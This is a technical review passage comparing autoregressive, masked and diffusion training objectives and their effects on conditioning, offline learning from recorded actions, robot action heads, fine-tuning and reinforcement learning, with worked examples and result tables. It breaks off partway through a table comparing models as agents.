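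Suppose a driver in a dataset turns left at a junction half of the time, and only the left road passes a lake. If the rest of the record mentions the lake, a model that fills in the turn can give left a probability of 1, for a loss of zero. A model given only the approach to the junction should give each direction a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. Training a model on the first prediction doesn't necessarily teach it to make the second, which is harder.

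Two papers at ICML 2026 formalise this problem. *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models* calls the difference in uncertainty an entropy gap and points out that the number of possible futures grows exponentially with their length. For example, twenty later tokens with two options each allow more than a million futures. Filling in the text step by step approximates an average over these futures, but it can increase the model's uncertainty when the model relies on later text it has guessed itself.

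A perfect masked diffusion model would not have this problem, because its prediction with all later tokens hidden is already the correct average. But real models are rarely trained on such predictions with all the earlier tokens visible, as they are when a user supplies a complete prompt. For the tenth token of a 20-token text, standard masked diffusion training hides all the later tokens in one of every 11 predictions, by weight in the loss. Only about one in 1.8 million predictions also has all nine earlier tokens visible. Networks generalise between similar patterns of hidden tokens, so the handicap is much smaller than this number suggests, but there is still reason to expect some.

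The other paper, *Objective-Induced Conditional Mismatch in Sequence Diffusion Models*, compares the internals of models trained with autoregressive, masked diffusion and modified diffusion objectives. The mismatch coincided with weaker circuits for carrying information in one direction along the text and with less compression of the context. Both papers propose hiding later positions more often than earlier ones, so that the model trains to predict the end of a text from a more complete beginning. In their experiments, this partly closed the gap and improved predictions from a prompt.

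Lu, Liu and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, which keeps the beginning of each training text intact and hides tokens only after a random point. In their most controlled experiment, two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model differed only in whether training also hid tokens in the beginning. Given an intact prompt, the model trained on intact beginnings had a loss of 3.950, compared with 4.019 for the other, and the gap was nearly the same in all three repetitions. The model with the lower loss gave the correct token about 7% more probability on average.

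Lu, Liu and colleagues also trained a 16-billion-parameter model with a fuller version of the method. After 400 billion tokens, it averaged 49.7 on 12 tests, compared with 47.3 for a model trained with ordinary diffusion, and it kept most of this lead after both models had the same further training. But the fuller version also trained the model to predict the next token within the intact beginning, so the gain may come partly from this autoregressive loss. In a smaller model, mixing ordinary diffusion with almost purely autoregressive training raised the average on six tests from 34.3 to 39.0, about as much as the new method did.

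As the researchers hid more of the beginning of the text, the fuller version lost its advantage at filling in missing words and then fell behind. Training for prompts seems to reduce the model's flexibility to work with words that users specify anywhere in the text. *Adaptive Block Diffusion* (2026) takes a broader approach, training one model on many combinations of intact beginnings and damaged sections.

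These remedies address what the model is trained on. In *Measuring and Reducing Train--Inference Mismatch in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Coquet, Pimentel and colleagues study a separate problem, in which a sampler produces partly finished texts unlike any the training procedure created.

### Models trained on recorded actions

Text is an indirect record of what people do, so researchers can test conditioning more directly by training models on records of an agent's states (the situations it was in), actions and rewards. The total reward is called the return. The aim is to get good behaviour from the records without letting the model practise.

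Decision Transformer, a model from 2021, applies next-token prediction to such records. It reads the return still to come along with the past states and actions, and predicts the next action:

Loss = −Σ log p(action | past states and actions, return)

When someone uses the model, the return is not yet known, so they enter a high one. The model then predicts the actions that the recorded agents took when they went on to earn that return.

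Carroll, Paradise and colleagues (2022), in *Uni[MASK]*, trained a BERT-like model on the same kind of record by hiding random parts of it. The user chooses the task by choosing what to reveal:

- To imitate the recorded agents, reveal the past and hide the next action.
- To reach a goal, also reveal the desired final state.
- To pass through certain places, reveal the states at those moments.
- To earn a certain return, reveal the return.
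- To predict the effect of an action, reveal the action and hide the next state.

For each record, the researchers drew a masking rate at random between 0 and 1, as in LLaDA's training on text. The main environment was a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door. Each record had ten steps and could be masked in about two million ways, so the model rarely saw the exact pattern for any one task during training. It could still perform all of the tasks above.

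Carroll and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task, which makes this one of the few comparisons that hold the data and architecture fixed. The model trained on random masks had a lower loss than the specialised models on half of the tasks. After fine-tuning on each task, it did better than the specialised models on every task except imitation, where the agent has only past information. The specialised imitation model was trained to predict every action from what came before, much like an autoregressive model. We would expect this result if learning to use future information makes a model worse at predicting from the past alone. However, in a larger maze with continuous movement, random masking followed by fine-tuning tended to help with imitation too.

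In *Masked Trajectory Models for Prediction, Representation, and Control*, Wu, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) adapted the masks to an acting agent, which cannot see the future. In each record, the model had to predict at least one hidden element without seeing anything after it. They found that this helped on most tasks.

On nine sets of records of simulated walking robots, the masked model scored 78.7 on average and Decision Transformer scored 74.7, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. The masked model scored higher on seven of the nine sets. The two models also differed in architecture, so the objective may not explain the gap. Trajectory Transformer, another model trained on next-token prediction, scored 78.9. It searches through possible futures before acting, whereas Decision Transformer predicts an action directly. How a system used its predictions therefore mattered at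 least as much here as the objective it was trained on.

Diffuser (Janner et al., 2022) applies diffusion to whole sequences of states and actions. A user can fix the first and last states and have the model fill in the route, or use a model of the return to guide each step towards a high score. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained this kind of planner on records of movement through a maze. It learned to solve the maze, but its routes tended to be longer than the recorded ones. The researchers trace the extra length to small local errors that still look like normal movement but each add a little distance. Someone who chose the records to limit a robot's power use would not get that limit, even though the robot reached its goal.

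### Action heads in robots

Modern robots often combine a model that reads images and instructions with an action head, the part that produces movements. The head usually generates a short series of movements at a time. As *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) explains, an autoregressive head converts movements into tokens and predicts them in turn, while a diffusion head starts with noise and refines the whole series. Many recent robots use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the developers mix the true movements with noise:

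Noisy movements = τ × true movements + (1 − τ) × noise

The network learns the direction from the noise to the true movements for every τ between 0 and 1. To generate movements, it starts from pure noise and follows this direction in a few steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that flow matching and diffusion overlap and differ mainly in details such as the noise schedule and the sampler.

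Comparisons between robots usually change many things at once. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) reports a cleaner test that changes only the action head, using either ACT, which predicts the movements directly, or MeanFlow, a version of flow matching that needs only one step.

| Action head | Passes through the head | Tasks completed | Calls per second | Energy per call |
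|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 | 52.4% | about 163 | about 2.1 J |
| Diffusion Policy | 16 | 53.8% | 27 | 12.9 J |
| Flow matching | 10 | 54.7% | 40 | 8.5 J |
| MeanFlow | 1 | 55.6% | about 163 | about 2.1 J |

The four heads' success rates differed by only 3.2 percentage points, while the slowest head used about six times as much energy as the fastest two. Generating movements by diffusion made little difference to how often the robot achieved its goal. But none of the heads was autoregressive.

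*OAT* (2026) emphasises that results for autoregressive heads depend heavily on how developers turn continuous movements into tokens. Converting a movement to the nearest token introduces a rounding error, which could make an autoregressive head look worse for reasons unrelated to its objective. *HiFlow* (Yashima, Seno and colleagues, 2026) avoids tokens. It first generates the average movement over a longer period and then fills in finer detail, with each level depending on the coarser ones before it. It did better than both diffusion heads and token-based autoregressive heads in simulations and on real robots. But it combines autoregression with flow matching, so its results don't show that autoregression alone works better.

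A fairer comparison would use the same trained model with both heads. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) describes a suitable design. A vision-language model learns to predict action tokens, and actions can come either from those tokens or from a separate flow-matching network that takes the model's internal representations as input. The flow loss trains only the separate network, so the model that interprets the scene and the instruction learns from token prediction in both cases.

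### When asking for success leads to gambling

Conditioning on a high return has a flaw that no choice of objective removes. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. Now take 1,000 records in which agents chose each action half of the time:

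| Action | Paid 10 | Paid 1 | Paid nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble | 25 | 0 | 475 | 0.5 |

If a user asks for a return of 10, the model predicts what agents did in the 25 records with that return. Those agents all gambled, so the model always gambles and earns 0.5 on average. The 475 losses have no effect on its choice, because none of them ended with a return of 10.

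Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, express the general rule with Bayes' theorem:

p(action | return) = p(action) × p(return | action) / p(return)

For the gamble, this gives 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.025 = 1. The prediction is correct, since everyone who won 10 had gambled. But it only infers which action probably came before a success. Choosing well requires predicting what will follow each action and averaging the returns, including those from failures.

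More data can't help, because the model's prediction is already right. For the same reason, autoregressive, masked and diffusion models would all gamble if they learned the records perfectly. Prompts may have a similar effect on language models. If a prompt begins the diary of someone who will be a millionaire by Friday, the model could reasonably continue it with the person buying a lottery ticket on Thursday.

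Here the user could avoid the problem by asking for a return of 1, since only the safe action returns exactly that. This doesn't work in general. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always returns 1 and the other is a gamble that returns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. If the agents in the training data chose the two actions equally often, a third of those that received 1 had gambled. A model asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17.

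Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which no target return makes the model choose the good action consistently. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise give 0. If the recorded agents chose the good action only 10% of the time, half of the rewards of 1 followed the bad action. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half of the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on a return of 0 makes it choose the bad action almost always.

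They also prove a limit on the damage. For a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

Requested return − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, and α is the smallest share of records that reach the requested return from any starting state. The bound also assumes that the user lowers the target as rewards arrive. If each action always has the same result, ε is zero and the model earns the requested return, provided that some records reached it. This helps explain the good results on simulated walking robots, where the same movement nearly always has the same effect.

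Even when luck plays no part, high returns may be too rare in the records to learn from. In another of their examples, the first move leads to a better or a worse branch. The recorded agents played the better branch badly, so their chance of scoring k points there fell in proportion to 0.1ᵏ, compared with 0.25ᵏ on the worse branch. A model asked for 5 points chooses the worse branch about 99% of the time. Only a much higher target would favour the better branch, and the number of records needed to include such a score grows exponentially with the length of the game. Conditioning on returns also can't, in general, join the good first half of one record to the good second half of another.

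### Repairs

Paster and colleagues propose conditioning on something that doesn't depend on luck. They prove that a model conditioned on a goal reliably achieves it only if knowing that the goal was met gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 10 doesn't meet this requirement, because it shows that the gamble succeeded.

Their method, ESPER, has three steps:

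1. A network sorts the records into groups according to how the agents behaved. A second network tries to use the groups to predict what the environment did next, and the training penalises groups that help it, which removes information about luck.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The final model learns to predict actions given that average, instead of the return in the individual record.

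In the example with 1,000 records, the winning and losing gambles would fall into one group with an average of 0.5, and the safe actions into another with an average of 1. A user who asks for the higher average gets the safe action. The table compares ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action. The highest possible average score is 1 on every task.

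| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| A version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL solved the gambling game because it averages over wins and losses before choosing. A model trained by masking could do something similar without new training, since it can also predict the return from an action. If the user hides the return and reveals each action in turn, a perfect model predicts an average return of 1 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, and a simple program can pick the larger. *M³PC* (2024) develops this approach. It uses a single masked model to propose actions, predict their consequences and estimate their returns, and uses these predictions to choose among those actions while the agent is acting.

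Making good decisions from these predictions therefore depends on choosing what to reveal and compare. It also depends on the records accurately reflecting what each action causes. If only players with inside information had gambled, the gamble would look profitable in the records, and a model would recommend it to a player without that information.

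## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under each objective

Conditioning can only draw out behaviour that a model already predicts. Developers who want a dependable agent usually train the model further. The model's self-supervised objective may make that training easier or harder.

An agent works in a loop. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), the model writes reasoning and an action, a tool returns a result, and the result is added to the context. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. To do this well, a model has to follow an instruction rather than just continue its text. It has to write valid actions, because one misplaced bracket can stop a command from running. It also has to use feedback, such as an error message, and choose actions that lead to good outcomes.

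Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good examples, can teach it to follow instructions, use the right format and respond sensibly to common errors. Developers usually add reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose actions by their outcomes. The model makes its own attempts, and a program scores them. The score can cover format as well as outcome. In *Agent World Model* (2026), an invalid tool call immediately ends the attempt with a negative reward. An attempt that ends normally earns 1 if it completes the task, 0.1 if it completes part of it and 0 otherwise.

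### Which objective benefits most from fine-tuning

In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested how the pretraining objective affects later fine-tuning. They trained models on the same 168 billion tokens with either next-token prediction or T5's span corruption. They then fine-tuned each model for 13 billion tokens on many tasks written as prompts, and tested it on tasks left out of the fine-tuning.

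The researchers paired each objective with three architectures. In a causal decoder, such as GPT, each token can use only earlier tokens. A non-causal decoder reads the prompt in both directions and then writes from left to right. An encoder-decoder, such as T5, does the same with separate networks for reading and writing. To train the last two architectures on next-token prediction, the researchers split each text at a random point. The model read the first part in both directions and predicted only the tokens in the second.

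The table shows average accuracy on a broad set of 31 tasks, where guessing scores about 33%, and on 11 tasks with many differently worded instructions, where guessing scores about 42%.

| Architecture | Objective | Broad set, before fine-tuning | Broad set, after | Instruction set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Autoregressive | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Non-causal decoder | Autoregressive | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
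| Encoder-decoder | Autoregressive | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder | Denoising | 37.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | Denoising | 37.7 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Denoising | 34.6 | 51.3 | 60.6 |

The denoising models' scores before fine-tuning come from halfway through pretraining, but the autoregressive models already scored between 39.6 and 42.4 at that stage, so next-token prediction produced more useful base models. The denoising encoder-decoder was the worst model before fine-tuning and the best on both sets afterward, so a poor base model can evidently be a good starting point for further training.

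The effect of denoising depended on the architecture. Denoising raised the encoder-decoder's final score on the instruction set by almost 15 points and the non-causal decoder's by about 1, but it lowered the causal decoder's score by about 1. A causal decoder can't use the text after a gap when it processes the text before the gap, so it may gain less from training to fill in gaps.

The researchers gave every model a similar computing budget, so the encoder-decoders had 11 billion parameters and the decoders 4.8 billion. On the broad set, the best denoising model led the ordinary GPT-style model by only 0.9 points. The tests also consisted of single questions with short answers. They measured how well a model learns to follow instructions, but not whether it can act, read the result and try again.

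A developer can also change the objective partway through pretraining. Wang and colleagues took a causal decoder trained on next-token prediction, let it read in both directions and trained it on span corruption for another 51 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it scored 54.9 on the instruction set, compared with 52.1 for a model that had continued next-token prediction for the same number of tokens. So a model's first objective doesn't by itself determine how well it will respond to fine-tuning.

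### Agents built on masked and denoising models

Researchers soon made practical use of how well denoising models performed after fine-tuning. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung, Hou and colleagues took the denoising model T5, which had been given some additional next-token training, and fine-tuned it on about 1,800 tasks written as instructions. The largest of the resulting Flan-T5 models scored 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The T5 model it came from scored about 26%, close to chance.

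Some early web agents also used these families. WebShop, which Yao, Chen and colleagues released in 2022, is a simulated shop with over a million products. Its agent used BART, a denoising model, to write search queries and BERT to choose among the available buttons and links. The best version bought a fully suitable product 29% of the time, compared with 59% for human experts. BERT scored each option instead of generating text, and the scores converted directly into probabilities, so the researchers could train its choices with ordinary reinforcement learning.

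Mind2Web (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used records of people completing tasks on real websites. A small masked model picked out promising parts of each page, and a fine-tuned Flan-T5 used them to choose the next action. On new tasks for familiar websites, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 got 52% of steps right, while GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, got 36%. Flan-T5 completed only about 5% of whole tasks without a mistake. The comparison favoured Flan-T5 because it had trained on similar records, but the results show that a denoising model could learn the format and choose sensible actions.

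Work on masked models continued on a smaller scale. In *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025), Clavié, Cooper and Warner fine-tuned ModernBERT, an updated BERT with 0.4 billion parameters, to follow instructions by filling in a single blank. The fine-tuned model scored close to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU. Such a model could choose an action from a list, but it still has no good way to write a long command or program.

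The objectives themselves partly explain why developers stopped building agents on these families. A denoising base model is of little use until someone fine-tunes it, whereas GPT-3 could do useful work immediately when given a few examples in its prompt. Denoising also provides fewer predictions to train on from the same amount of text. In the 2022 experiment, the loss covered 18% of the tokens under span corruption and all of them in the GPT-style model.

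Encoders that read in both directions also need more computation when used as agents. When a tool returns new text, the encoder has to process the whole history again, because the new text can change how it represents everything before it. A causal decoder keeps its earlier activations and processes only the new text. This greatly reduces computation in a long agent session, but the reduction comes from the attention pattern rather than the training loss.

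Investment probably explains most of today's gap in ability. The largest T5 model in the 2022 comparison was trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, while Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion and then fine-tuned far more extensively. Nobody appears to have trained a denoising model at that scale and then given it modern agent training. But the effects of investment and the training objective are hard to separate, because developers had good reason to invest in models that were useful from the start.

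### Training one model on two objectives

Developers may not have to choose. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, trained 50 models of 470 million parameters on different mixtures of two losses:

Combined loss = α × autoregressive loss + (1 − α) × masked diffusion loss

Each model was trained on 32 billion tokens in total, but some went through a smaller collection of text up to 128 times. The researchers averaged scores on nine tests, scaled so that 0 was chance and 100 was perfect. Without repetition, a model with α = 63/64 scored 26.9 and a purely autoregressive one scored 26.1. With 128 repetitions, the best mixture had α = 1/8 and scored 19.1. The purely autoregressive model badly overfitted the text and scored 9.4.

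When the text repeated at most 16 times, adding a small share of diffusion also made models better than diffusion-only models at judging text with context on both sides. Most of the mixed models could read a prompt in both directions without further training, and doing so raised their scores by more than a point.

In the 2022 experiment, all the models that gained from denoising read their prompts in both directions. A dual-objective model might therefore be useful as a base model and also respond well to fine-tuning. Samuel and Charpentier did not fine-tune their models or test them as agents, so this is a guess.

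### What reinforcement learning needs from a model

Reinforcement learning makes successful responses more probable. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the common method GRPO, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Here the average is 0.25, so the first attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. Training then changes the weights in this direction:

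Policy gradient = average of [advantage × ∇ log π(response)]

Here π(response) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The update makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for this with a likelihood ratio:

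Ratio = π_new(response) / π_old(response) = exp(log π_new − log π_old)

GRPO normally calculates this ratio for each token, but some methods calculate it for the whole response. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that GRPO also clips the ratio to prevent large changes. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, a good token has no further effect on the weights once its ratio passes 1.2, and a bad one has none once its ratio falls below 0.8.

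An autoregressive model gives the necessary log-probabilities exactly, in one pass through the network. A diffusion model can fill in the same response in an enormous number of orders and steps, and the response's total probability is the sum over all of them, which researchers can't calculate in practice. They can instead use the diffusion loss, which bounds the log-probability, but this loss is an average over random masks, and a training run has enough compute to sample only a few masks for each response.

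### How a small error distorts the ratio

Small errors in a log-probability matter because the ratio is the exponential of the difference between two log-probabilities. If a model gives a 200-token answer a log-probability of −100, an error of 1 is only 1% of that number, but it multiplies or divides the ratio by about 2.7. The table shows how errors in the difference affect the estimated ratio when the true ratio is 1.05.

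| Error in the difference | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 7.76 |

An error of 0.2 is enough to push the ratio above the limit of 1.2, so training fails to reinforce a good response. Random errors don't cancel out either. If the true ratio is 1 and the error is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, the estimated ratio averages (2.72 + 0.37) / 2 = 1.54.

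Even perfect averaging over masks would leave the gap between the bound and the true value. Suppose an update raises the true log-probability of a response from −50.0 to −49.9, a probability ratio of 1.11. If the gap also grows from 2.0 to 2.4, the bound falls from −52.0 to −52.3, and the estimated ratio is 0.74. The estimate wrongly indicates that the response became less likely. The estimated ratio is correct only if the gap stays the same.

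The sampler causes a further mismatch. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that diffusion models usually generate text in blocks, with low-confidence remasking, while the bound describes a model that fills gaps in random order. The responses therefore come from a different distribution than the one in the ratio. The paper cites earlier work in which such errors reduced performance and even made training collapse.

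Diffusion models add a source of error to reinforcement learning, which can be unstable even with exact probabilities. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter autoregressive model, found that small numerical differences between the generation and training software could grow until the reward crashed. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), runs without an importance ratio or clipping collapsed within 120 to 180 steps. One run that used each batch for a single update, which should keep the ratio at 1, also collapsed after about 900 steps.

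### Repairs for diffusion models

*d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a fast approximation of a response's log-probability. It hid the whole response, had the model predict every token in a single pass, and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model had actually written. It also hid random parts of the prompt, a different selection for each update, which made it possible to reuse each batch more often.

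This treats the tokens as independent, so it has the same "two egg" problem as a sampler that fills every gap at once. The method still helped. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked problems and reinforcement learning on each task, LLaDA's best score rose from 20.7% to 42.2% on Countdown and from 36.2% to 40.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised scores more than supervised fine-tuning alone. Zhao and colleagues reported the best score among several saved versions, which may slightly overstate the trained models' performance.

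**VRPO.** A more accurate estimate is possible at a higher cost. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, trained LLaDA on 350,000 pairs of responses, one better than the other. Their method compares how much the model in training has raised the probability of each response relative to a frozen copy of the original:

Score = β × [change in log π(better response) − change in log π(worse response)]

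The loss is −log σ(score), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so training pushes the score up. Each score requires four estimated log-probabilities. VRPO reduces their errors by using more masks, drawing each mask at a different masking rate, and giving the current model and the frozen copy the same masks. If a mask hides the hardest words, both models' estimates fall by a similar amount, and most of the error cancels.

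With one mask per estimate, the score had a variance of 44, or a typical error of about 6.6. An error that large can change a σ of 0.5 to 0.999 or 0.001. Using eight masks per estimate reduced the variance to 1. In a test with four masks, using different masks for the two models raised the variance from 2.2 to almost 2,200.

Task scores changed much less. On school mathematics problems, LLaDA scored 78.6% before this training, 80.1% after training with one mask and 83.3% with eight. Using separate masks, which made the variance very large, lowered the score on the same problems by less than a point and raised the score on one test of chat responses. Accurate estimates evidently help, but a model can learn from very noisy ones.

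VRPO has also been used to train agents. *DLLM-Searcher* (2026) found existing diffusion models weak at multi-step reasoning and at following a strict format for tool calls. It fine-tuned a diffusion model on records of a stronger model using a search tool, then used VRPO to favour records that led to correct answers.

**TraceRL.** Another solution is to record how the model wrote each response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, save the order in which the model filled the gaps, and calculate each token's probability from the words that were visible at that moment:

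log π(recorded steps) = Σ log p(tokens filled at step k | tokens visible before step k)

The model predicts the tokens within a step separately, so their log-probabilities add up. This sum covers only one sequence of steps that could produce the response and leaves out the sampler's choice of positions. But TraceRL trains on the contexts in which the model actually made its predictions. The full calculation needs one pass per step, so TraceRL merges neighbouring steps to save time.

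These contexts matter in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Dream on 2,000 worked solutions, either revealing them in Dream's preferred order or masking them at random, with about the same computation for each method. Dream solved 54.4% of the competition mathematics problems after training in its preferred order and 45.1% after training with random masking. For SDAR, a block diffusion model with blocks of four tokens, the order made a difference of only about one percentage point, presumably because small blocks leave little choice of order.

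Reinforcement learning with TraceRL then raised the 8-billion-parameter SDAR model's score on the same problems from 74.3% to 78.5%. The autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.0%, but this comparison is weak evidence about diffusion, because SDAR scored 74.3% before this training and, as Bie and colleagues note, its developers built it from the newer autoregressive Qwen3.

*Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) gives this approach a more rigorous basis. It treats each step of filling gaps as a decision and derives a policy gradient that doesn't require the probability of the whole response. A masked diffusion model can also fill one gap at a time from left to right. Its log-probability is then as exact as an autoregressive model's, but calculating it takes many more passes through the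 model.

Newer methods avoid the ratio. Tang and colleagues mask random words in a response and train the model to raise the response's log-probability, given the visible words, by an amount proportional to the advantage. The table compares methods that all started from LLaDA, including ESPO, which uses the bound in the ratio. Each score is an average over three response lengths, and some results come from earlier papers.

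| Training | Sudoku | Countdown | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.7% | 37.0% |
| d1's method | 22.2% | 33.9% | 37.7% |
| ESPO | 86.0% | 81.0% | 39.5% |
| GDSD | 89.4% | 83.1% | 40.6% |

The choice of method greatly changed what the same model could learn on the puzzles, so the weak early results came largely from immature methods rather than from a limit of diffusion models. The gains in mathematics were small with every method. Each puzzle also had its own training run, which is far from the broad training that produces a general agent. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) has since applied reinforcement learning to diffusion models on a larger scale, using the bound in place of the exact probability.

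### A strong base model and a weaker assistant

The best evidence on whether native diffusion models are harder to fine-tune comes from iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA. Nie, Min and colleagues trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026). The base model averaged 63.9 on eight tests, slightly above Qwen2.5 7B's 63.3, though Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 on seven tests, while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 averaged 77.1.

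The two averages cover different tests, so they don't show how much each model improved. Five tests appear in both sets:

| Test | iLLaDA base | Qwen2.5 base | iLLaDA tuned | Qwen2.5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
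| Basic programming (MBPP) | 57.8 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Average | 60.6 | 62.4 | 68.2 | 81.5 |

On these tests, fine-tuning added about 8 points to iLLaDA and 19 to Qwen2.5. The base iLLaDA already trailed Qwen2.5 in programming and competition mathematics, and those gaps grew the most.

Nie and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. The pattern of scores fits this explanation, because mathematics and programming answers are easy to check automatically, which makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. The original LLaDA was at the same disadvantage, since it also had only supervised fine-tuning. iLLaDA was still improving when its supervised fine-tuning ended after 12 passes through the data.

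Reinforcement learning alone may also not close the gap. iLLaDA trails Qwen2.5 by 19 points in competition mathematics, while the methods tested on LLaDA have added at most about 4 points on similar problems. Those experiments were small, and a stronger base model may gain more. But if the methods for diffusion models remain less effective, those models are harder to convert in practice, even if they have learned everything they need. The quality of the fine-tuning data, which differed between the two models, could matter as much as either factor.

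The result therefore shows that iLLaDA had less post-training, but not whether it would have benefited less from the same amount. Testing that would require training both base models with the same examples, rewards and number of attempts. Even that test would not isolate the effect of the objective, because the base models were pretrained on different text.

### What changes when a model learns from its own outputs

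Whatever the first objective was, on-policy reinforcement learning replaces the question of what text is likely with the question of what text earns a reward. Suppose an agent can answer a question at once, and be right 40% of the time, or search first and be right 90% of the time. In the training records, people searched 30% of the time. An autoregressive, masked, denoising or diffusion model that learns these records perfectly will also search 30% of the time. If q is its probability of searching, its expected reward is:

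Expected reward = 0.4 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q

This is 0.55 when q is 0.3 and rises steadily to 0.9 when q is 1. Training on this reward pushes the model towards always searching, because searching leads to better answers later. The model's outputs now affect its score, so the training no longer favours consequence-blindness. VRPO is a partial exception because it learns from a fixed set of responses, not new attempts, but it also favours responses for their quality rather than their frequency.

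Reinforcement learning can train a diffusion language model to choose the order in which it fills in text, whereas an autoregressive model writes in a fixed order. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes DCoLT, a method that treats filling the gaps as a train of thought and learns which positions to fill next.

The first objective can still influence the result through the model's starting probabilities. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is:

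π(action) ∝ π_original(action) × exp(average reward / β)

In the example, training raises the agent's search rate from 30% to 98% with a weak penalty (β = 0.1), but only to 41% with a strong one (β = 1). Even without a penalty, a model can learn only from actions it tries. If it searches 30% of the time, a group of eight attempts will include a search 94% of the time. If it searches once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group in 1,000 will include a search, so training will almost never reinforce searching.

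A sampler that reduces the variety of a model's attempts could therefore make it slower to train the model into an agent. Low-confidence remasking is a likely example, because it limited how many different problems LLaDA could solve over repeated attempts.

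## Diffusion and autoregressive models compared as agents

When tested as agents, some diffusion models fail almost completely, while others roughly match autoregressive models. Much of this variation comes from differences in training after pretraining. Comparisons of ready-made models reveal the least about the objective's effect because the models differ in nearly everything. In 2026, researchers built several more informative pairs, in which both models share training records or starting weights.

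### Ready-made models

Lu and colleagues tested four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones in the same agent program. Each model served as the backbone, the part that chooses the actions. The averages of 7.5% and 45.0% quoted earlier come from simulated worlds where the agent had to do household chores, carry out science experiments or follow instructions on a grid. It had up to 30 turns and wrote a short thought before each action. A separate benchmark, BFCL, tested whether the models could call software tools, in a single turn or over several. Its single-turn requests are split into live and non-live sets. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

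| Model | Type | Chores | Science | Grid | Single-turn tool calls (live) | Multi-turn tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | Autoregressive | 76.1 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 78.0 | 12.5 |
| Ministral-8B | Autoregressive | 45.5 | 13.3 | 36.6 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
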